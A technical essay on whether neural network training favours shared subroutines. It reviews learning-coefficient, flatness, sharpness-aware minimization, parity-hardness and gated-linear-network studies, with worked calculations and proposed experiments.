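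In the simplest test, a network had to pass five features through two hidden units and then recover them. The method found five directions, one for each feature, nearly parallel to the true ones. Moving the parameters along one direction mainly changed the output for its own feature, with small effects on others that interfered with it. The reconstructed gradients had an error of 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to this interference. They also recovered the directions almost perfectly in harder toy networks where several computations use the same weights, and they give preliminary results for a real transformer and an image network.

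One can turn the same idea into a simple count of shared parameters. Let $r_A$ be the number of independent behavioural gradients on the inputs of task A, $r_B$ the number on those of task B, and $r_{AB}$ the number on all the inputs together. The number of directions that both tasks use is

$$r_A+r_B-r_{AB}.$$

The count is $2+2-4=0$ with separate adders for prices and scores, and $2+2-2=2$ with a shared adder. It does not depend on how the parameters are arranged into neurons and layers. But few gradients in a real network are exactly dependent, so this count would also need a tolerance.

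### Learning coefficients of memorising and general solutions

Memorising is the opposite extreme from reuse, because the network stores a separate answer for every input, while a general solution uses the same parameters for all inputs. Modular addition is a convenient task for comparing the two. It is addition on a clock face with $p$ hours, so when $p=12$, 9 plus 5 is 2. There are $p^2$ possible pairs of numbers to add.

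Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, trained small networks on 80% of these questions and estimated the learning coefficient by random sampling around the trained weights. For comparison, they trained networks that had to memorise a table of random answers, constrained only so that swapping the two numbers gave the same answer. The estimate for modular addition grew in proportion to $p$, at about $8p$. For the random tables it grew roughly as $0.8p^2$, the number of answers in the training data, plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, the two formulas give 200 and 500 at $p=25$. They cross at about $p=10$, below which memorising a table would have a lower estimate than the general method.

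The reuse argument predicts this pattern, but the comparison involves two different tasks. A random table has no general solution, so its higher coefficient might reflect the difficulty of the task rather than how the network solves it. The overlap in sizes was also small. Panickssery and Vaintrob trusted their memorisation results mainly for $p$ between 5 and 25, and the primes they used for modular addition started at 23.

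Panickssery and Vaintrob also found that networks trained with $p=53$ had estimated learning coefficients within about 10% of each other, even though they contained between four and seven separate circuits for modular addition. This may be because the circuits all do the same task. If any one of several circuits is enough to keep the loss low, the loss behaves like the product $w_1^2w_2^2$, which has one effective parameter despite its two weights. Separate adders for prices and scores cannot replace each other, so spare copies for one task can add almost nothing to the coefficient, while separate copies for different tasks add much more. Panickssery and Vaintrob caution that real networks fit better with several circuits than this explanation implies, so the circuits are not merely substitutes for one another.

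Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, avoid the problem of comparing different tasks by following the same network through training. They used modular addition with $p=53$ and a network with 1,024 hidden units that square their inputs, averaging over 100 random starts. The networks grokked, meaning that they answered new questions well only long after fitting the training data. The coefficient, estimated from the training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new questions improved. Training accuracy barely changed during the fall, so a better fit is unlikely to explain it.

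Their formulas do not explain this drop so easily. For a typical general solution that uses all $K$ hidden units, they derive a coefficient of

$$\lambda=\tfrac{1}{2}K(3p-1),$$

which is 80,896 for this network. For a memorising solution, they derive a value between $\frac{1}{2}p(2p-1)$ and $\frac{1}{2}pK$, or between about 2,800 and 27,000. The general solution therefore has the *higher* coefficient by these formulas. Part of the reason is that the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen, which leaves its 108,544 weights out of the count. Cullen and colleagues note that a solution with fewer distinct working units has a lower coefficient. To get below 27,000, the general solution would have to use at most about 343 of its 1,024 units.

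The measurements don't clearly show such a saving. Among networks that generalized, the final coefficient grew in proportion to the number of hidden units. It should have stayed the same if every network used one fixed set of units and left the rest idle. In Panickssery and Vaintrob's networks, the coefficient grew more slowly than the network's size. The difference may come from the architecture or the training settings, but we can't assume for either set of networks that a general solution leaves all the spare capacity unused.

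Cullen and colleagues also tracked the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, a common measure of sharpness. It rose and fell with the learning coefficient until the networks generalized. After that, the coefficient kept falling for a while, but sharpness began to rise. In terms of the volume argument, the networks were constraining fewer directions, but more tightly. Replacing separate copies of a subroutine with one shared copy has the same two effects. One solution can therefore be broader than another by the learning coefficient but narrower by sharpness.

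Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, connect the same transition in modular arithmetic to both a collapse of redundant structure and a compression of information. If both happen together, we cannot tell from modular addition alone whether a lower coefficient comes from reuse or information loss.

### Theory that links flatness to lost information

Hebbar's small-network experiments gave little support to the idea that training favours networks that discard information. Separate studies have examined whether flatter networks discard more information.

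Achille and Soatto argued in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) that broader basins go with information loss. They reasoned that weights in a flat region can be stored less precisely and so need to contain less information about the training data. They proved a version of this using the Hessian at a minimum, then argued that a network with little information in its weights responds less to irrelevant details of its input.

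*A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017) states the second step for a single linear layer. The relevant quantity is the sum of the information that the layer's outputs carry about its inputs and the amount by which those outputs depend on one another. Under certain assumptions about the weights, the information in the weights determines this sum per output to within 1. A flatter network could therefore satisfy the bound by having more independent outputs, without losing any information about the input. The result does not count free directions.

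### Flat networks respond less to their inputs

Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, use a more concrete link, building on earlier work by Ma and Ying. A network's first layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, and everything afterwards depends on $x$ only through the product $Wx$. One can change this product slightly by changing $x$ or by changing $W$. For any small change to the input, there is a small change to the weights that has exactly the same effect on the output. If the output hardly responds to changes in the weights, it therefore hardly responds to changes in the input. In symbols,

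$$\|\nabla_x f\|\le\frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W f\|.$$

When a network fits the data perfectly under squared error, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues is proportional to the average squared size of the behavioural gradients. Low sharpness therefore puts an upper limit on how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input, though this limit also depends on the size of the weights. In the two-weight chain with $x=1$, the output changes by 1 for each unit of input at both (1, 1) and (100, 0.01). The limit is about 1.4 for the first solution but about 10,000 for the second, sharper one, where it is too loose to be informative.

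Chen and colleagues trained an image classifier with several learning rates and batch sizes. Higher learning rates and smaller batches gave flatter solutions that responded less to small changes in the image. They then trained 100 models for each of several combinations of dataset and network. In every combination, sharper solutions tended to be more sensitive to small input changes. Among 181 existing vision transformers, sharpness and sensitivity also rose together for most models, but only after adjusting for the size of the weights and inputs. Two families of models were clear outliers.

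These are correlations. The researchers changed the learning rate and batch size, either of which could affect flatness and sensitivity independently. The inequality makes a direct connection plausible, but it only gives an upper bound on sensitivity.

Low sensitivity is also different from information loss. A layer that divides its input by ten makes every change ten times smaller, but multiplying by ten recovers the input. Hebbar's argument requires different training inputs to produce the same activations, or activations that span fewer dimensions. The closest measure in this study is local dimensionality, the effective number of directions in which the output varies when the input changes slightly. It is 4 if the output varies equally in four directions and close to 1 if one direction dominates. Unlike sensitivity, it stays the same when the whole output is divided by ten.

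Chen and colleagues do not prove that sharpness limits local dimensionality, which correlated with sharpness more weakly than their other measures did. Local dimensionality fell as the network fitted its training data, but then changed in ways that sharpness could not explain. Their evidence is therefore strongest for the measures least relevant to Hebbar's claim.

### Making a network flatter on purpose

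An intervention gives better evidence of cause than a correlation. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023) trained networks with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method designed to find flat solutions. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. A larger distance means a stronger push towards flatness. They measured the "feature rank" of a layer, the number of principal components needed to account for 99% of the variation in its activations.

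SAM lowered the feature rank in several kinds of networks. The table gives some results for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 are vision transformers, and Mixer-B/16 processes images without attention. The ViT-L/16 figures come from one of the two versions tested.

| Model | Position in the network | Rank with standard training | Rank with SAM |
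|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Halfway | 412 | 346 |
| ViT-L/16 | Halfway | 387 | 250 |
| ViT-L/16 | Three quarters | 595 | 314 |
| Mixer-B/16 | Halfway | 425 | 369 |
| Mixer-B/16 | Three quarters | 301 | 477 |

The last row was the only exception in their ImageNet comparison. In the other rows, activations that span fewer dimensions should leave more of the next layer's weights nearly free, as in the count by Bushnaq and colleagues. But the remaining 1% of the variation could still matter if the tolerance is strict.

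A small network shows more of how SAM lowers feature rank. The network had three inputs, 100 hidden ReLU units and one output, and was trained to imitate a network with three hidden units. SAM reduced its feature rank from 19 to 4 (here using a 99.99% threshold). At the strongest SAM setting, 90 of the 100 hidden units were inactive on every training example. Those units held 360 of the network's 400 parameters, all of which could change slightly without affecting the output on those examples. The weights grew larger overall, so the units did not become inactive through shrinking weights, as they might under weight decay.

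SAM changes the training method, so something other than flatness might lower the rank. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that each SAM update to a two-layer ReLU network contains a term that lowers the total input to every active unit. SAM may therefore switch units off directly, and another method that reached equally flat solutions might keep more of them on. But in a vision transformer, most of the rank reduction came from attention layers, and the number of active units did not fall.

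The experiment also tests the opposite direction from Hebbar's argument, which starts with information loss and predicts flatness. Testing that argument would require forcing a network to discard information and then measuring its basin. Andriushchenko and colleagues forced low rank in one experiment by adding a narrow layer to a model that matches images with captions, but they were interested in accuracy, not the breadth of the basin. With the narrow layer, the error rate fell from 23.3% to 22.7% for one kind of search and rose from 22.2% to 22.9% for the other, whereas SAM lowered the two rates by 4.7 and 3.0 percentage points. Lower rank alone therefore did not reproduce the benefit of SAM.

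### Comparing shared and separate solutions at equal loss

None of these studies compares the breadth of shared and separate solutions to the same tasks at the same loss. The circuit studies look for reuse without measuring breadth. The studies of modular addition measure breadth, but compare memorizing solutions with generalizing ones. A direct comparison would be fairly simple, because one can build both solutions by hand in the same network.

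A network with ten inputs between 0 and 1, two inputs that label the task as A or B, 40 hidden ReLU units and one output can be built with shared or separate subroutines for the two tasks. Both tasks have the same target function of the ten inputs, defined by a random network with 20 ReLU units. In the shared design, 20 units copy this random network, with zero weights from the labels, and large negative biases keep the other 20 off. In the separate design, 20 units copy it for task A, and a large negative weight from label B turns them off during task B. The other 20 copy it for task B, and a large negative weight from label A turns them off during task A. Both designs match the target on every input, so both have zero loss.

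We can predict the effective parameter counts if no two units of the random network switch on for the same inputs and the data are varied enough. Each unit in the separate design needs the correct values for ten incoming weights, a threshold and an outgoing weight, minus one for rescaling, so it constrains 11 parameters and the 40 units constrain 440. Each working unit in the shared design needs the correct threshold under both labels, so it constrains 12 parameters and the 20 working units constrain 240. The idle units constrain none. Halving the tolerance should therefore require about 220 more bits of precision in the separate design and 120 more in the shared one.

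Damaging a single working unit would distinguish the shared design from the separate one, because it causes errors on both tasks only if both use that unit. Deleting the whole hidden layer would not distinguish them, because it would ruin both tasks in either design. The designs also differ in their number of common directions, $r_A+r_B-r_{AB}$, which is $220+220-240=200$ for the shared design and zero for the separate one.

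The same network can separate the effects of reuse and information loss. If every set of ten numbers appears under both labels, the shared design merges the two copies of each set by giving them the same activations, which discards the label. If the tasks use different sets of numbers, the shared design need not merge any inputs, but it still constrains 240 parameters. A gap in basin breadth that appears in both setups would come from reuse, and any extra gap in the first setup would come from merging.

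The built solutions would mainly test the arithmetic and the methods of estimating the coefficient. Repeating the comparison with trained networks would be more informative. One could fix the label weights to force one design or the other, train everything else from random starting points until the losses match, and then release the fixed weights before measuring. In these networks, the leftover units would probably not be perfectly idle, and the two halves of the separate design might compute the function in different ways. If the shared networks still had much lower coefficients over a wide range of tolerances, the result would support the ideal count in its first direct test. One could then make task B rarer, or multiply its correct answers by 1.2, to see whether the advantage shrinks as the calculations for rare tasks and interface parameters predict.

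## Does training find the solution with the fewest effective parameters?

The last step of the reuse argument is that training is more likely to end up in a larger basin. Watanabe proved a version of this for Bayesian learners. Among solutions with equal loss, those with the lowest learning coefficient have almost all the probability as data accumulate. With limited data, a less accurate solution can still be more probable if its coefficient is low enough, as the shared adder was for taxed prices.

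Gradient descent, by contrast, starts from one random point and keeps moving downhill, so it never compares the volumes of distant basins. More starting points may well lead to a large basin than to a small one, but Watanabe's theorem doesn't cover that.

### Sampling weights without gradient descent

Researchers can test how much gradient descent matters by comparing it with "guess and check", which draws random weights until a network fits the training data. This method finds each solution with a probability proportional to the solution's volume in weight space. If networks found this way did as well on new data as trained ones, volume alone might explain why trained networks generalize.

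Early results conflicted, as Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) recount in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. Peleg and Hein (2024) found that guess and check generalized worse than gradient descent. But they could test only two-class problems with at most 32 training examples, because random weights almost never fit more. Yang and colleagues (2026) used techniques from molecular dynamics to estimate volumes on larger datasets. In many of their models, the typical solution generalized about as well as a trained network, or better.

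Pakman and colleagues tested dataset sizes in between. They restricted every weight to −1 or 1 and used a guided random walk to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The table shows accuracy on new images for their smallest network, which has about 76,000 weights. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Training images | Typical random solution | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
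|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the training set grows. This is true in percentage points, but that gap also tends to shrink when both methods approach 100% accuracy. On MNIST, the random solution made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, and it also fell on MNIST when gradient descent used small batches of images. So it's unclear whether the two methods would converge with more data. The experiment measured accuracy rather than effective parameters, and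 a network can be accurate without sharing subroutines.

In one case simple enough for proofs, the answer depends on the network's shape. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) studies networks that reconstruct a matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. In the experiments, the matrix had 25 entries and rank 1, and the network was given 15 measurements. If the network has few but very wide layers, random weights produce a matrix whose entries are almost independent random numbers. Fitting the 15 measurements gives no information about the remaining 10 dimensions, so guess and check does no better than chance. Gradient descent from small initial weights still recovers the matrix.

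Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank 1, so guess and check also gets close to the right answer in a deep linear network.

The result for wide networks concerns what happens as the width grows at a fixed tolerance, whereas the reuse argument concerns what happens as the tolerance shrinks in a fixed network. Alexander and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't settle whether guess and check would work at any given width if the tolerance were strict enough. But it does show that complicated solutions can far outnumber simple ones in a wide network at a realistic tolerance.

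### A compact solution that gradient descent misses

Even if the most compact solution has by far the largest volume, gradient descent may be unable to reach it. Dmitry Vaintrob, one of the two researchers behind the modular-addition estimates, raised this objection in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a discussion with fellow researchers Lucius Bushnaq and Kaarel. Bushnaq's slides had presented deep learning as roughly favouring short programs. Vaintrob replied that training favours efficient solutions only locally, among small changes to what the network already does. To reach the final algorithm, he argued, training needs a "learning story", a path of gradual improvements from a random starting point.

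Vaintrob's main example was parity. A network sees $n$ bits and has to tell whether the number of 1s in some subset of them is odd or even, without being told which bits are in the subset. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes a compact solution for the parity of all $n$ bits, a tree of $n-1$ identical units that each combine two values. With 64 bits, the tree has 63 units and 504 parameters, so the learning coefficient is at most half that, 252. By Watanabe's formula, a Bayesian learner's expected error would eventually fall to at most about $252/m$ after $m$ examples, or 0.025 after 10,000.

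To see why gradient descent has trouble, write each bit as 1 or −1, so that the correct output $y$ is the product of the chosen bits. For the squared error, the slope of the loss with respect to a parameter $\theta$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[f\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\right]-2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[y\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\right].$$

Only the second term depends on which bits were chosen. It measures the correlation between the correct output and $\partial f/\partial\theta$, which is a function of the input. Any two of the $2^n$ possible parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. The squared correlations of $\partial f/\partial\theta$ with all $2^n$ parities therefore add up to no more than the average square of $\partial f/\partial\theta$. A typical parity accounts for only a $2^{-n}$ share of this total.

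With 64 bits, the part of the slope that depends on the right answer is typically about $2^{-32}$, or one part in four billion, of the size of $\partial f/\partial\theta$. Training would need about $2^{64}$ examples, or $10^{19}$, to detect it above the sampling noise. But ordinary algebra can identify the chosen bits from fewer than 100 examples, by treating each example as a linear equation in which $1+1=0$.

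*When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (2020) proves that slightly noisy gradient descent fails to learn a randomly chosen parity unless the gradients are exponentially precise or the number of steps is exponentially large. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that one-hidden-layer ReLU networks also fail on any particular parity above a minimum size, such as the parity of all the bits.

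These results have limits. According to *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), a network can learn parity from a carefully designed starting point. Networks can also learn parities of a few bits, because there are only about 42,000 ways to choose 3 bits out of 64, compared with $2\times10^{18}$ ways to choose 32. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) finds that gradient descent learns these parities in nearly as few steps as are thought necessary for any method that tolerates noisy data.

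Training can also stall without a bad local minimum. The tree network has none of the usual kind, in which a network with the smallest possible weights gets stuck above the lowest loss. But *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* finds a point where the network has half-learned parity on $n$ bits and every downhill path has order at least $n/2$. With 64 bits, the loss along such a path falls at best as the 32nd power of the distance, so moving by 0.1 lowers it by roughly $10^{-32}$ at most.

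This matters for reuse because a parity tree repeats one simple computation, and most of the tree is useless until the rest is in place. Training is more likely to build a subroutine if that subroutine alone lowers the loss on some of the training data. Vaintrob similarly argued that a network could solve parity if it first learned enough language and logic from a richer task, but that its solution would then be less compact.

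Bushnaq answered "I agree with this" and described the slides as a simplified toy story for a talk, so the two didn't disagree about whether the most compact solution is always reachable. Vaintrob's objection is compatible with a weaker claim, that training favours low effective parameter counts among the solutions it can reach. But those solutions may not be very compact. Kaarel described early findings on networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, in which the output seemed to be a sum of many small circuits, each only somewhat better than chance. Vaintrob expected trained networks to be more modular than the optimal solution for this kind of reason.

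### Does a low coefficient pick out simple functions?

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that even a learner that followed volume exactly might not prefer simple functions. The learning coefficient depends on how a model's parameters determine its function, and one can design a model in which complicated functions have low coefficients.

Skalse's example was a polynomial with 15 parameters. The coefficient of $x^4$ is a single parameter, the coefficient of $x^3$ is a product of two, and so on down to the constant term, which is a product of five. If the only training point is (1, 1), both $f(x)=1$ and $f(x)=x^4$ fit it. Skalse claimed that $x^4$ has the lower learning coefficient because more parameters can vary around it without changing the function.

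This example does not quite work. Changing the parameter in front of $x^4$ always changes the output at $x=1$, so the perfect fits form a smooth surface and all have an effective parameter count of 1. If the data determined the whole polynomial, both functions would have a count of 5, and only the logarithmic factor in the volume would favour $x^4$.

But Skalse's general point is correct, and a model with one parameter is enough to show it:

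$$f_w(x)=1-w+wx^4+w(w-1)^2.$$

This model computes the constant 1 at $w=0$ and $x^4$ at $w=1$. If every training example has $x=1$ and a correct output of 1, the loss is $w^2(w-1)^4$. The coefficient is 1/2 for the constant function and 1/4 for $x^4$. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the basin around $x^4$ is ten times as wide as the one around the constant function. After 10,000 examples, a Bayesian learner favours $x^4$ by about ten to one, so at $x=2$ it would usually predict 16 instead of 1.

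Daniel Murfet replied that the learning coefficient and the length of the shortest program measure different things. The coefficient measures how many bits are needed to make a nearly correct parameter setting more accurate, and this number can be low even for a function that people find complicated. Murfet also agreed that singular learning theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalize well, but thought it comes close to explaining how a model with far more parameters than data can generalize at all. Carroll, who had written one of the posts that Skalse criticized, thought the polynomial was an unusual case and that low coefficients tend to go with simple functions in practice. Skalse agreed, at least for neural networks.

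Murfet also objected to reading the coefficient as a measure of how much of parameter space a solution fills, since the overall size of the region affects only the constant $c$ in the volume formula. A solution that reuses shared subroutines could therefore have a low coefficient and still fill less of parameter space than other solutions at the tolerances training reaches.

Skalse's criticism weakens the comparison between shared and separate subroutines less than it weakens the general theory. Both designs give the same outputs on the training data, and researchers can count their constraints directly in a given network, without assuming that a low coefficient means a simple function. But the criticism does mean that showing a solution has few effective parameters isn't enough to show that it will generalize well, as the list of holiday rules also illustrates.

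The participants also disagreed about how closely gradient descent resembles Bayesian sampling. Skalse thought the two behaved much alike in practice, so treating networks as Bayesian learners was not a serious problem. Murfet considered the gap wider, and Vaintrob thought it "much more important than many people realize", citing networks that memorize modular addition although they could have learned the general method. Skalse pointed out that a Bayesian learner would also memorize occasionally, since the memorizing solution has some probability, and asked whether networks memorize more often than the theory predicts, but nobody gave a figure.

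### Why shared pathways learn faster

Another argument for reuse does not depend on volume. If several tasks use the same parameters, each task's errors help train those parameters, so they improve faster than parameters that serve only one task. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) worked this out in *The Neural Race Reduction* for gated deep linear networks, which have no activation functions but use gates to switch parts of the network on or off depending on the input.

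The simplest case has two weights in a row. Suppose $K$ equally common tasks each have to pass a number through unchanged. Each task has its own input weight $a_i$, and a second weight $b$ carries the result to the output. In the shared design all tasks use the same $b$, whereas in the separate design each has its own. The gates open only the pathway for the current task. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss for the shared design is

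$$L=\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(1-a_ib)^2.$$

The tasks are all alike, so suppose every $a_i$ has the same value $a$, and let $e=1-ab$ be the remaining error. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt}=\frac{1}{K}\,b\,e,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a\,e.$$

The first equation contains the factor $1/K$ because each input weight is active on only one example in $K$. The shared weight is active on every example, so its rate does not contain this factor. In the separate design, both weights are active on one example in $K$, so both rates contain $1/K$.

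Under the shared equations, $Ka^2-b^2$ never changes. If the weights start out tiny, it stays tiny, so $b$ is close to $\sqrt{K}\,a$ once they have grown. In the separate design, $a$ and $b$ stay equal if they start equal. Writing $u=ab$ for the strength of a pathway, we get

$$\frac{du}{dt}=\frac{2}{\sqrt K}\,u(1-u)\ \text{ (shared)},\qquad \frac{du}{dt}=\frac{2}{K}\,u(1-u)\ \text{ (separate)}.$$

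The shared pathway therefore learns $\sqrt K$ times as fast, or ten times as fast for 100 tasks.

If a network contains both kinds of pathway, they all learn from the same error, and the separate ones stop growing once the shared one has removed it. In the time the shared pathway takes to become $G$ times as strong, each separate one becomes only $G^{1/\sqrt K}$ times as strong. The table gives the time each design needs to get halfway when trained alone from a strength of 0.0001. The last two columns show how much of the final output comes from the separate pathways when both kinds train together.

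| Tasks $K$ | Time to halfway, separate | Time to halfway, shared | Separate part, starting at 0.0001 | Separate part, starting at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 6% | 37% |
| 10 | 46 | 15 | 0.2% | 19% |
| 100 | 461 | 46 | 0.03% | 12% |

The shared pathway ends up performing nearly all of the computation when the initial weights are small, but with larger initial weights, the separate pathways already perform part of it before the shared pathway can become dominant.

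Saxe and colleagues studied a larger version with $M$ kinds of input and $M$ kinds of output, where any input may have to go to any output. A hidden layer in the middle can serve some or all of the $M^2$ routes, and they show that it learns faster the more routes it serves. They then trained such networks on MNIST with 100 ways of scrambling the images and 100 ways of relabelling them, giving 10,000 tasks. After training on about 40% of the routes, the networks did almost as well on the other routes as on those they were trained on. This is evidence of reuse, since a separate pathway for an untrained route would have learned nothing.

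Networks with far fewer routes or with large initial weights still fitted their training data but failed on the rest of the data. In both cases the shared pathways had too small an advantage.

### When speed does not lead to clean sharing

In these calculations, the researchers chose the gates in advance and all tasks needed the same computation. If two tasks need opposite outputs for the same input and share every weight, their gradients cancel and the shared pathway learns nothing. If the tasks need slightly different outputs, such as sums with and without a 20% tax, the shared pathway quickly learns a compromise and separate pathways can then learn the difference.

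An ordinary ReLU network has to learn its own gates, since each unit switches on or off according to its input. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) shows that on several small tasks, ReLU networks follow the same learning curve as the fastest-learning gated linear network they could imitate.

The solution that training finds fastest is sometimes the one with less sharing. In one task, the network has to sort four points into two classes. The first two coordinates of each point are 1 or −1, and the class depends on whether they are equal. The third coordinate is $\Delta$ for one class and $-\Delta$ for the other, so a network could classify the points using only the third coordinate.

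A shared pathway learns faster only if the signals from different examples add up. Here, a pathway shared by both points in a class gets a learning signal of $\Delta/2$, because the points' first two coordinates cancel. A pathway for a single point gets a signal from half as many examples, but without any cancellation, so its signal is $\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}/4$. The two signals are equal at $\Delta=\sqrt{2/3}$, about 0.82. Below that, the single-point signal is stronger, and the ReLU networks learned a separate pathway for each point, even though a simple rule based on the third coordinate would have worked.

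Jarvis and colleagues also trained ReLU networks to list the properties of objects in three contexts. Some properties were the same in every context and others applied in only one. The networks learned a common pathway, active in every context, and three others that were each active in two contexts rather than only one. Each of these three gave partly wrong answers, which the other pathways corrected. With four and five contexts, each pathway except the common one was active in all but one context. Jarvis and colleagues prove for the three-context task that no other arrangement available to a ReLU network with one hidden layer learns as fast.

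The network reuses parameters here, but not quite a subroutine, because no single pathway computes a specific result that each context needs. Damaging one pathway would harm performance in several contexts, which an experimenter might mistake for evidence of a shared subroutine. The tasks were also small and highly structured. Jarvis and colleagues note that their method is useful only when a few pathways describe the network, and a large language model may need far too many.

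### Comparing speed, weight decay and volume

Weight decay also favours sharing, but the saving is smaller than in the ideal count if each task needs its own input weight. In the two-weight network, a separate pathway with $ab=1$ has a sum of squares of at least 2, so $K$ separate pathways have a total of at least $2K$. If the tasks share $b$ but each has its own $a$, the sum is $b^2+Ka^2$, which reaches its minimum of $2\sqrt K$ at $b=\sqrt K\,a$. For 100 tasks, sharing therefore lowers the minimum from 200 to 20.

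Gradient descent from tiny weights also ends close to $b=\sqrt K\,a$, even without weight decay. Speed and weight decay therefore lead to the same solution here, so we can't tell from small weights in a trained network which of them was responsible.

Volume does not clearly favor either design in this network. Both must satisfy one equation per task, so both have $K$ effective parameters. Sharing saves none here because a task's interface could compute everything the subroutine does. The shared design has fewer weights, but its pathways cannot be rescaled independently. Training from small weights still produces sharing, so reuse in a trained network is not by itself evidence for the volume argument.

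Weight decay can also fail to favour a single copy. Suppose two identical pathways perform the same task and their outputs sum to 1. If each pathway has one weight, setting both weights to 0.5 gives a sum of squares of 0.5, compared with 1 for using only one pathway, so weight decay favours keeping both. With two weights in series per pathway, the smallest sum of squares is 2 whether one or both are used. With three, it is 3 for one pathway and about 3.8 for two equal pathways, so weight decay favours one. The effect of weight decay on duplicates therefore depends on the depth of the subroutine.

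The three explanations differ most clearly for rare tasks. The volume argument gives little reason to share with a task that makes up one example in 10,000, but learning speed strongly favours sharing. Suppose the common task has already trained its pathway to $a=b=1$. The rare task then only needs to learn its own input weight, which takes about 7,000 units of time to get halfway. A separate pathway starting at a strength of 0.0001 would take about 46,000 units to get halfway. Weight decay also favours sharing, since the size of the weights does not depend on how often a task occurs.

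An experiment could therefore train networks without weight decay on one common task and one very rare task that need the same subroutine. If the networks shared the subroutine at a loose tolerance, speed would be a better explanation than volume. Repeating the experiment with larger initial weights would test this further, because the speed advantage should shrink while the effective parameter counts stay the same.
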